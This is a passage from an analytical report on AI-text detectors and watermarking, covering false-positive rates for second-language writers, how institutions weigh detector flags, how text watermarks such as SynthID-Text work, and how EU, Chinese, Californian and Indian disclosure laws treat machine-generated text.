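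The annotator hypothesis could still be true, but the direct evidence for it is weak. Kenyan prose could resemble a chatbot's even if the hypothesis is false, because both draw on formal written English. Running detectors on these writers' work would be a more useful way to find out whether the detectors are unfair to them.

### Measured error rates

*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested free detectors on several varieties of English, including Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The table gives each detector's FPR, followed by its TPR on machine-generated imitations of the same texts. It omits a fourth detector, RADAR, because the published figures for it are inconsistent.

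| Detector | Singlish | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 74% / 67% | 80% / 66% | 65% / 88% |
| E5-small | 65% / 9% | 29% / 2% | 3% / 0% |
| ZipPy | 2% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 1% / 0% |

E5-small flagged human-written Singlish as machine-generated far more often than it flagged standard American English or machine-generated Singlish. Desklib was unusable on all three varieties. ZipPy performed almost equally on them, but only because it labelled nearly everything human.

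The differences may not be due to dialect, because each variety came from a different collection and the Singlish texts were short phone messages, which detectors often misjudge. BAID also includes longer American school essays. Desklib wrongly flagged 23% of those by English-language learners and 15% of those by other pupils. Stowe and colleagues had found almost no difference between the two groups when they ran the same detector on similar essays with a different threshold.

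BAID is also a poor guide to the complaints of Nigerian and Kenyan writers, who say that people suspect them because their English is formal. Singlish, by contrast, is informal, and Singapore is a rich country. The benchmark has no separate results for Nigerian, Kenyan, Indian or Filipino English, and neither Chooi nor Juzek and Ward ran a detector on any of these varieties. This work therefore provides no basis for estimating the size of any bias against these writers.

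Chooi recommends testing detectors on varieties of English associated with annotators, which would not be difficult. The written Nigerian texts in Chooi's study predate ChatGPT and contain about 400,000 words, enough for some 800 passages of 500 words. If a detector flagged none of them, its actual false positive rate would probably be below 0.4%, though that limit would be somewhat higher if many passages came from the same authors. The texts belong to the International Corpus of English, which also covers India, the Philippines and East Africa.

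### Access to better detectors

Commercial detectors usually make far fewer mistakes than free ones, at least in English, so people who can't pay may have to rely on less accurate results. Pangram's December 2025 page lists up to four free checks a day, which may be enough for a journalist with one suspicious statement, but a teacher with 60 essays would need 15 days. Turnitin lists its newest AI detection languages under its Originality add-on, so a university with a more basic licence may not have them.

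A national licence can reduce the inequality between universities. In Türkiye, the public body ULAKBİM provides Turnitin's Originality module to every university, according to Bilkent University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection feature*. But a licensed detector may not work in the local language, and Turnitin's could not check Turkish essays until October 2026.

These examples show what access can cost, but not how many newsrooms or universities in poorer countries have it. Reports about deepfakes don't provide that number either, because they usually concern images, audio and video. The human rights organisation WITNESS, for example, runs a rapid response service that helps journalists and fact-checkers examine suspected fakes in those formats.

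General-purpose chatbots may make good detection cheaper. The literary magazine *Granta* gave Nazir's story to Claude, and the response was that a human had almost certainly not written it unaided. The best current models can match Pangram on English documents, but older ones do much worse, so a newsroom that uses an old or free model could get a confident answer that is little better than a guess. Accused writers have the same problem, because a "human" result from a free tool is weak evidence against a "machine-generated" result from a paid one.

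## What a verdict can justify against an individual writer

A flag from a good detector is a reason to look more closely at a text, but it is rarely enough to justify punishing the person who submitted it. An institution needs more evidence for actions that do more harm, and a university that expels a student does far more harm than a magazine that declines a story.

### Choosing a tolerable rate of false accusations

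Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first set a policy cap, the highest false positive rate it will accept, then calibrate each detector to that cap and compare how much machine text each one still catches. This allows a fair comparison between detectors with very different scoring scales. An institution that worries more about missed machine text can cap the miss rate instead.

The table gives the share of machine texts that each commercial detector missed at three caps. The ranges cover four language models.

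| Detector | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% | Cap of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.1% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% | 0–0.8% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% |

GPTZero missed 100% of machine texts under the 0.5% cap on false positives, apparently because it gave about 14 of the 1,992 human passages the same top score as the machine texts. No threshold could clear those passages without clearing the machine texts too, so GPTZero could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. A school that tightened its cap from 1% to 0.5% would go from catching at least 97% of machine texts to catching none.

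Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, but their collection is too small to test it, because one false flag in 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%. To be 95% confident that a detector's FPR is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 human-written texts with no false flags, compared with about 300 for a cap of 1%.

A detector can meet a cap on false positives on average and still exceed it for some kinds of writing. GPTZero's overall FPR was 0.7%, but it was 2.4% on product reviews, which made up a tenth of the human passages and about a third of the false flags. The same can happen to second-language writers, or to everyone who writes in a particular language, so an institution has to check the cap separately for each group. If one group's rate is too high, the simplest remedy is to raise the threshold for everyone until that group meets the cap, which means missing more machine-generated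 text. Sometimes no useful threshold exists, as Ozaman found for public detectors in Kazakh.

Jabarian and Imas expect a strict cap to protect students who use tools such as Grammarly, but that is doubtful unless the institution also calibrates on lightly corrected essays, which Pangram frequently flags. The institution also needs to recheck the threshold regularly, because detectors' accuracy often changes in less than a semester as language models change, according to guidance from the University of Kentucky.

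### Combining a flag with other evidence

Suppose 5% of essays are machine-written and a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. A flag then raises the probability that an essay is machine-written from 5% to 83%, as in the earlier base-rate table. Further evidence is easier to add using odds and likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio shows how much more common a piece of evidence is in machine texts than in human ones:

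likelihood ratio = Pr(evidence | machine) / Pr(evidence | human)

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The odds that the essay is machine-written start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The flag's likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 1%, or 90, so the odds rise to 90 to 19, a probability of about 83%. If the essay also has a second sign that is ten times as common in machine texts as in human ones, the odds rise to 900 to 19, a probability of about 98%.

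That second step is valid only if the sign and the flag are independent, meaning that a wrongly flagged human essay is no more likely than any other human essay to show the sign. Suppose the sign is unusually plain wording, found in 50% of machine texts and 5% of human ones. If the detector also reacts to plain wording, perhaps 40% of the human essays it wrongly flags are plain. The likelihood ratio among flagged essays is then only 50/40, or 1.25, and the probability rises from 83% to 86%.

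Detectors also share errors. In the study by Liang and colleagues, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of 91 TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have agreed on about three at most. A flag from a second detector is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems. So is a second flagged essay by the same student, because the student's style may have triggered both flags.

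Many institutions ask a person to confirm a detector's flag. The table shows what different kinds of confirmation add to that flag. The rows for readers are based on Russell and colleagues' results for articles by GPT-4o and on the assumption that the reader's errors are independent of the detector's.

| Evidence added to the flag | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the text is machine-generated |
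|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83% |
| Independent sign | 10 | 98% |
| Plain wording, which the detector also reacts to | 1.25 | 86% |
| Agreement of a practised reader | 23 | 99% |
| Agreement of a reader who doesn't write with AI | 1.1 | 84% |

The 99% figure is probably too high, because a practised reader and a detector may both react to the same favourite words. The reader should also judge the essay without knowing it was flagged, preferably mixed in with other essays, since someone who knows may look for reasons to agree. Fortune (2025) notes that practised readers' expertise is not widespread and that individual judgment can be inconsistent, so institutions that need consistency turn to software. Most teachers' agreement with a detector adds almost nothing to the case.

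An institution must decide for itself how much certainty is enough, but a calculation can make that choice explicit. If it considers one wrongful punishment as bad as *k* missed cases, it should punish only when the probability of guilt exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). This threshold is 95% for *k* = 20 and 99% for *k* = 100. Punishing on the flag alone, at 83%, makes sense only if the institution considers a wrongful punishment less bad than five missed cases.

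### What institutions do with a flag

The newsletter platform Substack leaves the judgment to readers. *Substack promotes human content with 'scan for AI' feature* (McPhee, 2026) reports that since 21 July 2026, readers have been able to scan a new post with Pangram to see what percentage of it is AI text. Net Influencer's *Substack Launches AI-Detection Tools With Pangram to Flag AI Generated Content* reports that the scan works on texts of more than 100 words and runs only when someone requests it. Writers can check drafts before publication, switch off scanning for any post, and explain their methods in a "How I make this" statement. In one such statement, a writer explains that English is not their first language and that AI shapes the prose, "never the substance".

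A Substack spokesperson said that scans do not affect how readers discover posts and that writers can report and remove results they believe are wrong, according to 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’*. Despite these safeguards, readers may treat a missing scan as an admission of AI use, and they can damage a writer's reputation without hearing the writer's side. Pangram estimates its false positive rate at about one in 10,000, which would produce about 100 false flags in a million human-written posts.

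Editors can act on less evidence than universities can, because they may reject a text for almost any reason. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the ghostwriter Sally McGraw says a prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample, which she says was entirely her own work. The client told NPR that the decision was based on experience and fit. McGraw now avoids certain words and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping her writing will look human. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, does not screen manuscripts with detectors but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. His rule is that suspect submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation".

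In *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?*, the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, argues that a publisher who cancels a book contract because of a detector or an accusation alone commits a material breach. It wants publishers to disclose their methods and give authors a full chance to defend themselves. The Guild also ran five detectors on ten of its own articles from 2022 or earlier. Pangram rated every article 0% AI, Originality.ai rated none above 1% and Grammarly none above 9%. ZeroGPT's ratings reached 76%, and Sidekicker.ai rated every article at least 71%. The Guild concludes that most detectors are unreliable, although three of the five did well on this small sample.

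Some accusations begin with readers rather than software. According to Friedman, who writes about the publishing industry, readers who analysed the text of the novel *Shy Girl* produced the first evidence in that case, before the publisher Hachette withdrew the book.

Washington State University switched off Turnitin's detector in February 2026. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, calculates that a false positive rate of 1% would have meant about 1,485 false flags among the 148,547 assessments checked in one term. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the university's hearings on AI use cleared the student because the accuser had submitted only a detector's result. A student who had used AI could also be cleared for lack of other evidence, so this doesn't mean that a third of the flags were wrong.

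Some teachers objected in a faculty forum post, *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*. The university already prohibited accusations based only on a detector's result, and these teachers had used flags to decide which submissions to compare with a student's earlier writing. Their objection has merit, because the failed cases came from colleagues who broke the rule. But the number of failed cases shows that such a rule is hard to enforce once a teacher has a percentage to cite.

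*SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026) describes nine South African universities. Some have dropped detectors, one never adopted them, and many say that a flag is not conclusive evidence. In May 2026, Berkeley Law banned nearly all use of AI in coursework, according to *Proving Humanity* (Authors Alliance, 2026). But Davis lists Berkeley among the universities that don't allow Turnitin's detector in misconduct cases, so enforcing the ban will require other evidence.

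The number of universities leaving Turnitin is a poor measure of distrust in detectors, because universities can leave for other reasons. The University of Southampton's *Announcement of moving away from Turnitin* attributes its decision to the company's plan to train AI on students' work. Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026) reports that University College London is reviewing its use of Turnitin over similar concerns.

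### The case for and against using detectors

Machine-generated text also harms people who write honestly. *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when it temporarily closed submissions to everyone. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) cites a survey in which the share of UK undergraduates who put AI text directly into assessed work rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026. Students who write their own essays compete with these students for grades.

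The best detectors rarely flag human writing in English. Teachers who stop using them will still suspect students, and if they rely on their own impressions, they will probably accuse more honest writers, because readers without much practice wrongly flag human texts far more often than the best software does. Critics of detectors seldom address this comparison.

Their best argument is that a student who wrote an essay alone in one evening may have no way to prove it after a false flag, and a percentage gives no reasons that the student could rebut. A low false positive rate reduces the number of such cases, but even if only one honest writer in 10,000 is flagged, that writer has the same problem. A French-born student in an executive MBA programme at Yale is suing the university after being accused of using AI in an exam. *When the Algorithm Is Wrong* (Sever, 2026) summarises the student's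 allegations, which include pressure to confess falsely, denial of due process and discrimination against a second-language speaker, and warns that universities risk legal liability if they treat detectors as conclusive.

Enforcement has drawbacks even when the flags are right. Reagle's *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* describes policing AI misuse in university courses. An unprecedented number of students dropped out in the first week, and Reagle's teaching evaluations were the lowest since at least 2019. Reagle now plans to assign less writing.

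### Other evidence, and a fair hearing

Drafts and version histories are useful mainly because they don't depend on the style of the finished text. A file that shows an argument changing over several days supports the writer's account. A missing history is much weaker evidence against it, because honest people also write on paper or dictate, as Jamir Nazir says he did. A version history records when words entered the file, but that doesn't always show when they were composed or who composed them.

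A conversation can test whether a student understands the essay and can explain the choices made in it. But a nervous student may explain an honest essay badly, and many second-language students write better than they speak. Someone who has studied a machine-generated essay may also explain it well. Interviews also take staff time. If two members of staff spent 20 minutes on each of the 1,485 false flags in Davis's estimate, they would need 990 staff hours, not counting interviews with students whom the detector had flagged correctly.

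Some companies offer to certify that a text is human-written. Friedman expects writers to bear the cost, and notes that some services require special software, while Verify My Writing uses Pangram. A certificate from Verify My Writing is therefore not independent evidence against a flag from Pangram.

Do, who runs an educational technology company, argues that the burden of proof should rest with the institution, and that it should publish the false positive rate it assumes and consider what that rate means for its own international students. Accused writers also need to see the evidence. At Washington State, Turnitin showed its report to instructors but not to students. A writer should at least know which detector and version produced the flag, what threshold it used, and how often that detector wrongly flags similar human writing. Someone who took no part in the original decision should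 hear any appeal and look for new evidence, because running the same detector again will usually return the same score.

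## Marking text at the source, and what disclosure laws can require

Detectors and readers have to infer where a text came from, because ordinary text contains no record of who or what wrote it. The company that runs a language model can add such a record, called provenance, as the model generates text. The two main forms for text are watermarks, which are statistical patterns in the model's word choices, and signed metadata, which is attached to a file. The EU's AI Act has required companies to mark text from new AI systems since 2 August 2026, and from older systems since 2 December.

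### How a watermark gets into the words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, introduced a scheme that much later work builds on. Before the model picks each token, software combines a secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to split the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens. The same key and preceding tokens always give the same split, but the split looks random to anyone without the key.

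The software then adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the model's score for every favoured token. This multiplies the token's weight by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2, before the software rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a 50% probability each and only "overcast" is favoured, the probability of "overcast" rises to 88%. After "The capital of Kenya is", the model might give "Nairobi" 99% and some other word 1%. If only the other word is favoured, "Nairobi" still has a probability of 93%. Most of the mark therefore goes into choices where several words would do, although in the Nairobi example the chance of a wrong answer also rises from 1% to 7%.

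To check a text, one needs the key and the model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, but not the model itself. The checker recreates the split at every position and counts how many tokens were favoured. If the favoured share of the vocabulary is γ, about that share of the tokens in an unmarked text will be favoured by chance. For a text with T tokens, of which G are favoured, the test statistic is

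z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of favoured tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count in unmarked text. With 200 tokens and γ = 0.25, chance would give about 50 favoured tokens. If the checker finds 80, the excess is 30, the standard deviation is 6.1 and z is about 4.9. About one in two million unmarked texts would score that high.

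*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, gives two real examples for a marking method that favours half the vocabulary. A marked passage about turtles had 72 favoured tokens out of 100, for a z-score of 4.4, above the threshold of 4. An unmarked passage had 51 out of 91, for a z-score of 1.15.

Longer texts are easier to check. At γ = 0.25, a text with 40% favoured tokens reaches a z of 4.9 at 200 tokens but only 2.4 at 50, and it needs about 134 tokens to reach 4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues got an average z above 5 from as few as 35 tokens, but they used beam search, which compares several possible continuations before choosing one. Chatbots usually draw each token at random, which leaves a weaker mark.

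### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind announced a different scheme for its own products in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024), and its researchers described the text version, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* later that year. It changes how the software draws each token without altering the model's scores. In a three-round version, the software draws eight candidates from the model's own probabilities, often including the same word several times. The candidates then compete in pairs. In each round, the key and the preceding tokens determine which words are favoured, and a favoured candidate beats an unfavoured one. Ties are settled at random. Four candidates survive the first round and two survive the second, and the winner of the third becomes the next token.

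A single round with two candidates shows why this need not distort the writing. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. The two draws are both "overcast" 36% of the time, both "grey" 16% of the time, and different 48% of the time. The key matters only when they differ. If it favours only "overcast", that word is chosen 84% of the time. If it favours only "grey", "overcast" is chosen 36% of the time. If it favours both or neither, the figure stays at 60%. The average over all possible keys is also 60%, so over many sentences each word appears about as often as it would without a watermark. When one word has a probability of 99%, the two draws differ only about 2% of the time, so the key rarely affects the choice.

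According to Nature Asia, SynthID-Text has one mode that strengthens the watermark at the expense of some text quality and another that preserves quality. Google tested the second mode on about 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot and found no loss of quality. Watermarking required negligible extra computation.

In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic announced that Claude models would use a version of the same method. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 Claude models that watermark text, including several from before August 2026. Six of the older models do so less reliably. Neither page gives an error rate for any language.

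### Why signed metadata suits files

To add signed metadata to a file created by a model, the provider's software writes a note about the file's origin, computes a short digital fingerprint of the contents, and signs both with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has changed the file or the note. Anthropic and many other companies follow an open standard for this called C2PA.

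Forging such a signature is practically impossible without the private key, but the label is attached to the file, not the words. If a student submits an essay as a PDF, the metadata may come with it, but pasting the same essay into a web form transfers only the characters and loses the label. A watermark survives copying because it is encoded in the choice of words.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires companies that sign it to put both digitally signed metadata and a watermark into text inside a PDF, Word or HTML file. Plain text needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens needs no mark. Companies may also log what their models write so that they can look up a suspicious text later, but the code does not accept logging as a substitute for a mark.

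Neither watermarks nor signed metadata is both hard to remove and hard to misuse. Puccetti points out that a watermark that survives editing can remain after someone changes the text's meaning, so the altered statement may be wrongly attributed to the model. Signed metadata prevents this but is easy to remove, and combining the two helps only while both are present.

### The case for marking

Supporters of marking can argue as follows:

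1. Detectors and readers make too many mistakes, and spread them too unevenly, to enforce a rule that people must disclose AI text.
2. A watermark's false positive rate (FPR) can be set in advance and should depend little on how fluently a person writes.
3. Enough language models will carry marks for checking to be worthwhile.

If all this is true, a disclosure law should rely on marks. The code's drafters evidently accept the claim about detectors. They concluded that "forensic detection", meaning detection without a mark, was not mature enough to meet the Act's requirements, and made it optional.

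For long English texts, that claim is now too strong, because the best detectors rarely flag human writing and catch most text that a model wrote from scratch. The claim is more accurate for short posts, text from some new models and many languages other than English. A disclosure rule also has to be enforceable against people who deny having used AI, and a style score gives them nothing specific to rebut. A regulator could still use a good detector to decide which publishers to ask for records, because asking a publisher for records does much less harm than fining it.

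### Can a watermark's error rate be set in advance?

To estimate a detector's FPR, a tester needs a large sample of human writing like the writing it will be used on. A watermark's FPR can mostly be calculated. *BiMark* (2025), which presents another watermark, explains that an unmarked text has a favoured share close to γ because the key assigns tokens to the favoured list at random. The FPR at a given z threshold is therefore the p-value for that z. A threshold of 4 gives about one false flag in 31,600 unmarked texts, and 5 gives about one in 3.5 million.

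A watermarking key determines which tokens are favoured regardless of how plain or correct they are, so a small vocabulary or a spelling mistake doesn't make a writer more likely to use them. This is an advantage for second-language writers, who have had good reason to distrust detectors that respond to predictable wording.

But the arithmetic assumes that each token is an independent trial, and repetition breaks this assumption. If a phrase appears four times, its tokens are favoured or unfavoured together all four times. As an extreme example, suppose a text of 200 tokens consists of 50 different token choices, each made four times after the same preceding words. The true standard deviation of the count is then twice what the formula gives, and the FPR at a threshold of 4 is about 2.3% instead of one in 31,600. Writers who rely on a few set phrases would therefore be at greater risk of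 being falsely flagged. Counting each repeated sequence only once makes the FPR nearly independent of style again.

Checking for several companies' marks also increases the number of false flags. A watermark test finds only marks made with its own key, so a teacher who doesn't know which chatbot a student might have used has to run many tests. Ten independent tests with a threshold of 4 would together flag only about one unmarked text in 3,200. If each test had a false positive rate of 1%, they would together flag nearly 10% of unmarked texts. Nakajima and Mizuno had the same problem when they combined 23 detectors.

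The true positive rate (TPR) is much less predictable because it depends on how freely the model could choose its words. A story leaves more choices open than a list of dates. Language should matter too, because words in low-resource languages often split into several tokens, and the later, predictable tokens add length but carry almost no mark. At three tokens per word, a 200-token text has only about 67 words. A watermark could therefore have the same FPR in English and Kazakh but a much lower TPR in Kazakh.

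Only tests in each language can show how large that difference is. The code requires companies to test their marks on content of varying length, size, diversity and meaning, but doesn't list language among them. It also sets no maximum error rate. A company could meet these requirements with good average results but little evidence of how well its marks work in Swahili or Bengali.

Editing and translation after a model has written a text weaken its watermark and can make it undetectable.

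### Which models carry marks?

By the end of July 2026, about 190 organisations had signed the code, and the European Commission lists 95 signatories to the part on marking. Those 95 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, so the companies behind the most widely used Western chatbots have promised to watermark longer texts. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and xAI are not on the list. If they offer their systems in the EU, they must still obey the Act and show regulators in some other way that their marking is adequate.

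A signature also doesn't prove that a company already marks its text. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* reports that OpenAI adopted Google's SynthID for images in May 2026, and it describes text as the hardest format to mark reliably. Even at Anthropic, two models that were unmarked on 23 September were on the list of marked models by 8 November. Whether a Claude text could contain a mark therefore depends on when the model wrote it.

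Watermarking is harder to ensure with open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Most watermarks, including SynthID-Text, come from the software that picks the tokens, and whoever runs the model controls that software. The developer can supply a watermark but can't make people use it.

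Puccetti suggests structural marking for open-weight models, which builds the mark into the weights during training. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), the first draft of the code also suggested this. The final code only encourages model developers to include a watermark, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) says its requirements for marking at the model level were softened. Even a mark in the weights may not last, because people often train open models further. Puccetti opposes restricting open-weight models to solve the problem.

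The third claim is therefore plausible for casual use of the big commercial chatbots, but weak for propagandists and others with a strong reason to hide their use of AI, because they can choose a model that does not mark its text.

### What a found mark and a missing mark mean

If a checker finds a mark in a share *m* of machine-generated texts and has a false positive rate of one in 31,600, it finds marks *m* × 31,600 times as often in machine text as in human text. A missing mark is much less informative. Nearly every human text lacks one, but so does a share 1 − *m* of machine texts, so its absence multiplies the odds of machine origin by only about 1 − *m*.

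The table gives the probability that a text is machine-generated after a check, for two base rates.

| Machine texts with a detectable mark | Mark found, base rate 5% | No mark, base rate 5% | No mark, base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.8% | 3.6% | 41% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 2.1% | 29% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.5% | 9% |

Finding a mark is strong evidence that a machine generated the text, even when few models add one. A missing mark would prove that a person wrote the text only if *m* were 100%, which is impossible while some models are unmarked and some texts are too short for a mark to be detected. The figures for missing marks also overstate the evidence of human authorship in contested cases, since someone who plans to deny using AI is more likely to pick an unmarked model. The absence of one company's mark is even weaker evidence. Anthropic states that its test can neither confirm that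 a person wrote a text nor recognise another company's model.

The calculation assumes that every text is either unaided human writing or fully machine-generated. But a mark shows only that a model chose much of the wording, and Anthropic acknowledges that the mark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this."

### Who can check

A watermark is useful only to people with access to the test. In a manuscript completed in January 2026, Puccetti found that no major provider offered an easy way to check text for its mark. Anthropic's test is now in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations. The code allows this restriction because watermark results for plain text can be unreliable or misleading to non-experts. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their tests work together, for example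 by routing a query to the right company or adding a public signal to the text that identifies whose test to use.

The code guarantees access only within the EU. Anthropic watermarks text worldwide because, it says, it has no durable way to limit the watermark by region. A school in Nairobi may therefore receive many watermarked essays without a guaranteed way to check them.

Outsiders can't easily work out for themselves whether a model is watermarked. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to do so for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says has a watermark. Desyatirikov started from a published test that asks a model to copy a short sentence containing a number and then choose one of four words, such as names of fruits. The watermark depends on the preceding tokens, so changing the number should change which word the model tends to pick. The test detected the watermark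 in a small open model to which Desyatirikov had added SynthID-Text, but found no sign of one in Claude in ten set-ups.

Desyatirikov found one possible reason. SynthID-Text leaves a word unmarked if the same preceding tokens have occurred before. If this check includes the user's request, a model that copies a number from the request leaves the next word unmarked, which is where the test looks for the mark. When Desyatirikov set up the open model this way, the test gave a null result, although the watermark was still active elsewhere. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude works like this.

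A redesigned test found a shift of 0.57 in Fable's preferences, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that were not yet marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some numbers more often than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand. A different open model without any watermark also showed a shift of 0.59. The best evidence came after Anthropic began marking the two other Claude models, when one of them developed a shift as large as Fable's, with no refusals. That makes a watermark the more likely explanation, but reaching even this tentative conclusion took thousands of queries and a lucky chance to compare a model before and after marking. A regulator who wants to verify a company's marking needs the company's test, and preferably the technical details too.

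### What EU law requires of text

Article 50 of the AI Act puts separate duties on companies that provide AI systems and on organisations that use them. Article 50(2) requires providers to add machine-readable marks that make text and other output "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marks must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems as far as technically feasible. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026).

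Article 50(4) requires organisations that use AI to disclose it visibly, but for text the duty covers only what is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. It doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper whose editor checks an AI-written report doesn't have to label it, but a website that publishes such reports automatically does. The duty doesn't cover class essays, job applications or private emails.

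Freshfields says that under the code, organisations relying on the exemption must identify who is editorially responsible and document how review works, but needn't keep a record for every text. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* stresses that the review must be genuine. A watermark can show that a model probably generated the words of a news report, but not whether an editor read them before publication. A regulator would need the publisher's records or a witness to prove a breach, so even a perfect detector would only help it decide which publishers to question.

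### China, California and India

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, go further than the EU on text. Providers must add a visible notice to AI text in many services and put a hidden label in the metadata of files. Providers may supply text without the visible notice if a user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling, but they must keep a record. Users who publish AI-generated content must declare it.

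Online platforms must then sort what people post into three categories. If a file's metadata marks it as AI-generated, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If there is no such metadata but the user declares AI use, the platform labels the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is no such metadata or declaration but the platform finds other signs of generation, it labels the content as suspected AI.

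The last category depends on the kind of detection that the EU's code treats as immature. Posts are often short, which makes detection harder, and platforms handle many of them. If a platform wrongly flagged 0.1% of a million human-written posts a day, it would label 1,000 of them as suspected AI. "Suspected" is more accurate than stating that a post is AI-generated, but readers may pay little attention to the difference.

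California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as the EU's marking duty. It requires large providers to include hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio and to offer a free tool for checking them, but it doesn't cover text. India's 2026 amendment to its rules for online intermediaries, in force since 20 February, also leaves out text because it defines synthetic content as audio, visual or audio-visual. Large social media platforms there must ask users to declare such content and take technical steps to verify their declarations.

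| Law | Covers text? | Main requirement | What enforcement depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) | Yes | Machine-readable mark by the provider | The provider's own test |
| EU, Article 50(4) | Some published text | Visible disclosure by the publisher | Records of editorial review |
| China | Yes | Visible notice, and metadata in files | Metadata, users' declarations and platforms' detection |
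| California | No | Hidden disclosure and a free checking tool | The provider's own tool |
| India | No | Visible label and metadata | Users' declarations and platforms' checks |

Leaving text out of disclosure laws has a drawback, since a false news story can do harm without a picture. But it also keeps California and India from requiring disclosures that are hard to verify. A law that relies on people to declare machine-generated text mostly affects those willing to be honest.

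### What marks and disclosure cost second-language writers

Whether a second-language writer's text carries a mark depends on the kind of help the writer gets. Suppose a 300-token essay is checked with γ = 0.5, and 70% of the tokens the model chose freely are favoured. If the model corrected only 5% of the tokens, the average z is 0.3, and the essay would almost never reach a threshold of 4. If it rewrote 20%, the average z is 1.4 and the chance of a flag is below 1%. If it translated the whole essay, the average z is 6.9 and a flag is nearly certain.

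Writers who use AI to fix their grammar are therefore less likely to be flagged by a watermark than by a detector such as Pangram, which often flags lightly corrected essays. But a writer who drafts an essay in Swahili and has Claude translate it gets the same watermark as someone who asks Claude to write the essay. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the EU's final guidelines exempt translation, but Anthropic says that Claude's translations carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who have Claude clean up or translate their own drafts could cause those drafts to be marked as AI-generated. The risk is small when Claude makes only light corrections.

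Visible labels can lose the same distinction. The first draft of the EU code separated "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content, but the final version dropped that classification. Its basic label has only the letters "AI", and adding "generated" or "modified" is optional, although Freshfields reports that icons with an explicit word such as "modified" were clearer and more noticeable in user tests. Even with "modified" on the label, a reader can't tell whether a model translated a finished argument or supplied half of it.

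EU law requires little of individual writers. A blogger who drafts a political article in Turkish, has it translated into English, checks the result and takes responsibility for publishing it would probably not have to label it. Broader rules set by schools, journals and employers are likely to do most of the harm to writers. If second-language writers use AI for language help five times as often as native speakers, and readers rate every disclosed text lower by the same amount, a rule that makes everyone disclose such help gives second-language writers an average penalty five times as large. A writer who doesn't disclose the help avoids the penalty unless someone finds a mark left by the AI tool and asks about it.

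An institution can reduce this penalty by asking what the model did instead of whether anyone used one, and by stating in advance which uses it allows. It also needs a way to check the answers. A draft in the student's first language can help confirm that the student wrote the original of a translated essay, which a watermark can't do. The evidence is stronger if the student can discuss the draft in that language. Schools that accept AI translation should tell students to keep those drafts.

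## Overseeing AI-generated persuasion when texts cannot be reliably identified

Before an election, regulators may want to know how much of the political text online is machine-generated, who is spreading it, and whether it changes anyone's mind. Watermarks and disclosure rules help little against covert campaigns, detectors are less reliable on short posts, and outsiders seldom see private messages. Regulators can still learn a good deal without determining who wrote any particular text.

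### How persuasive language models are

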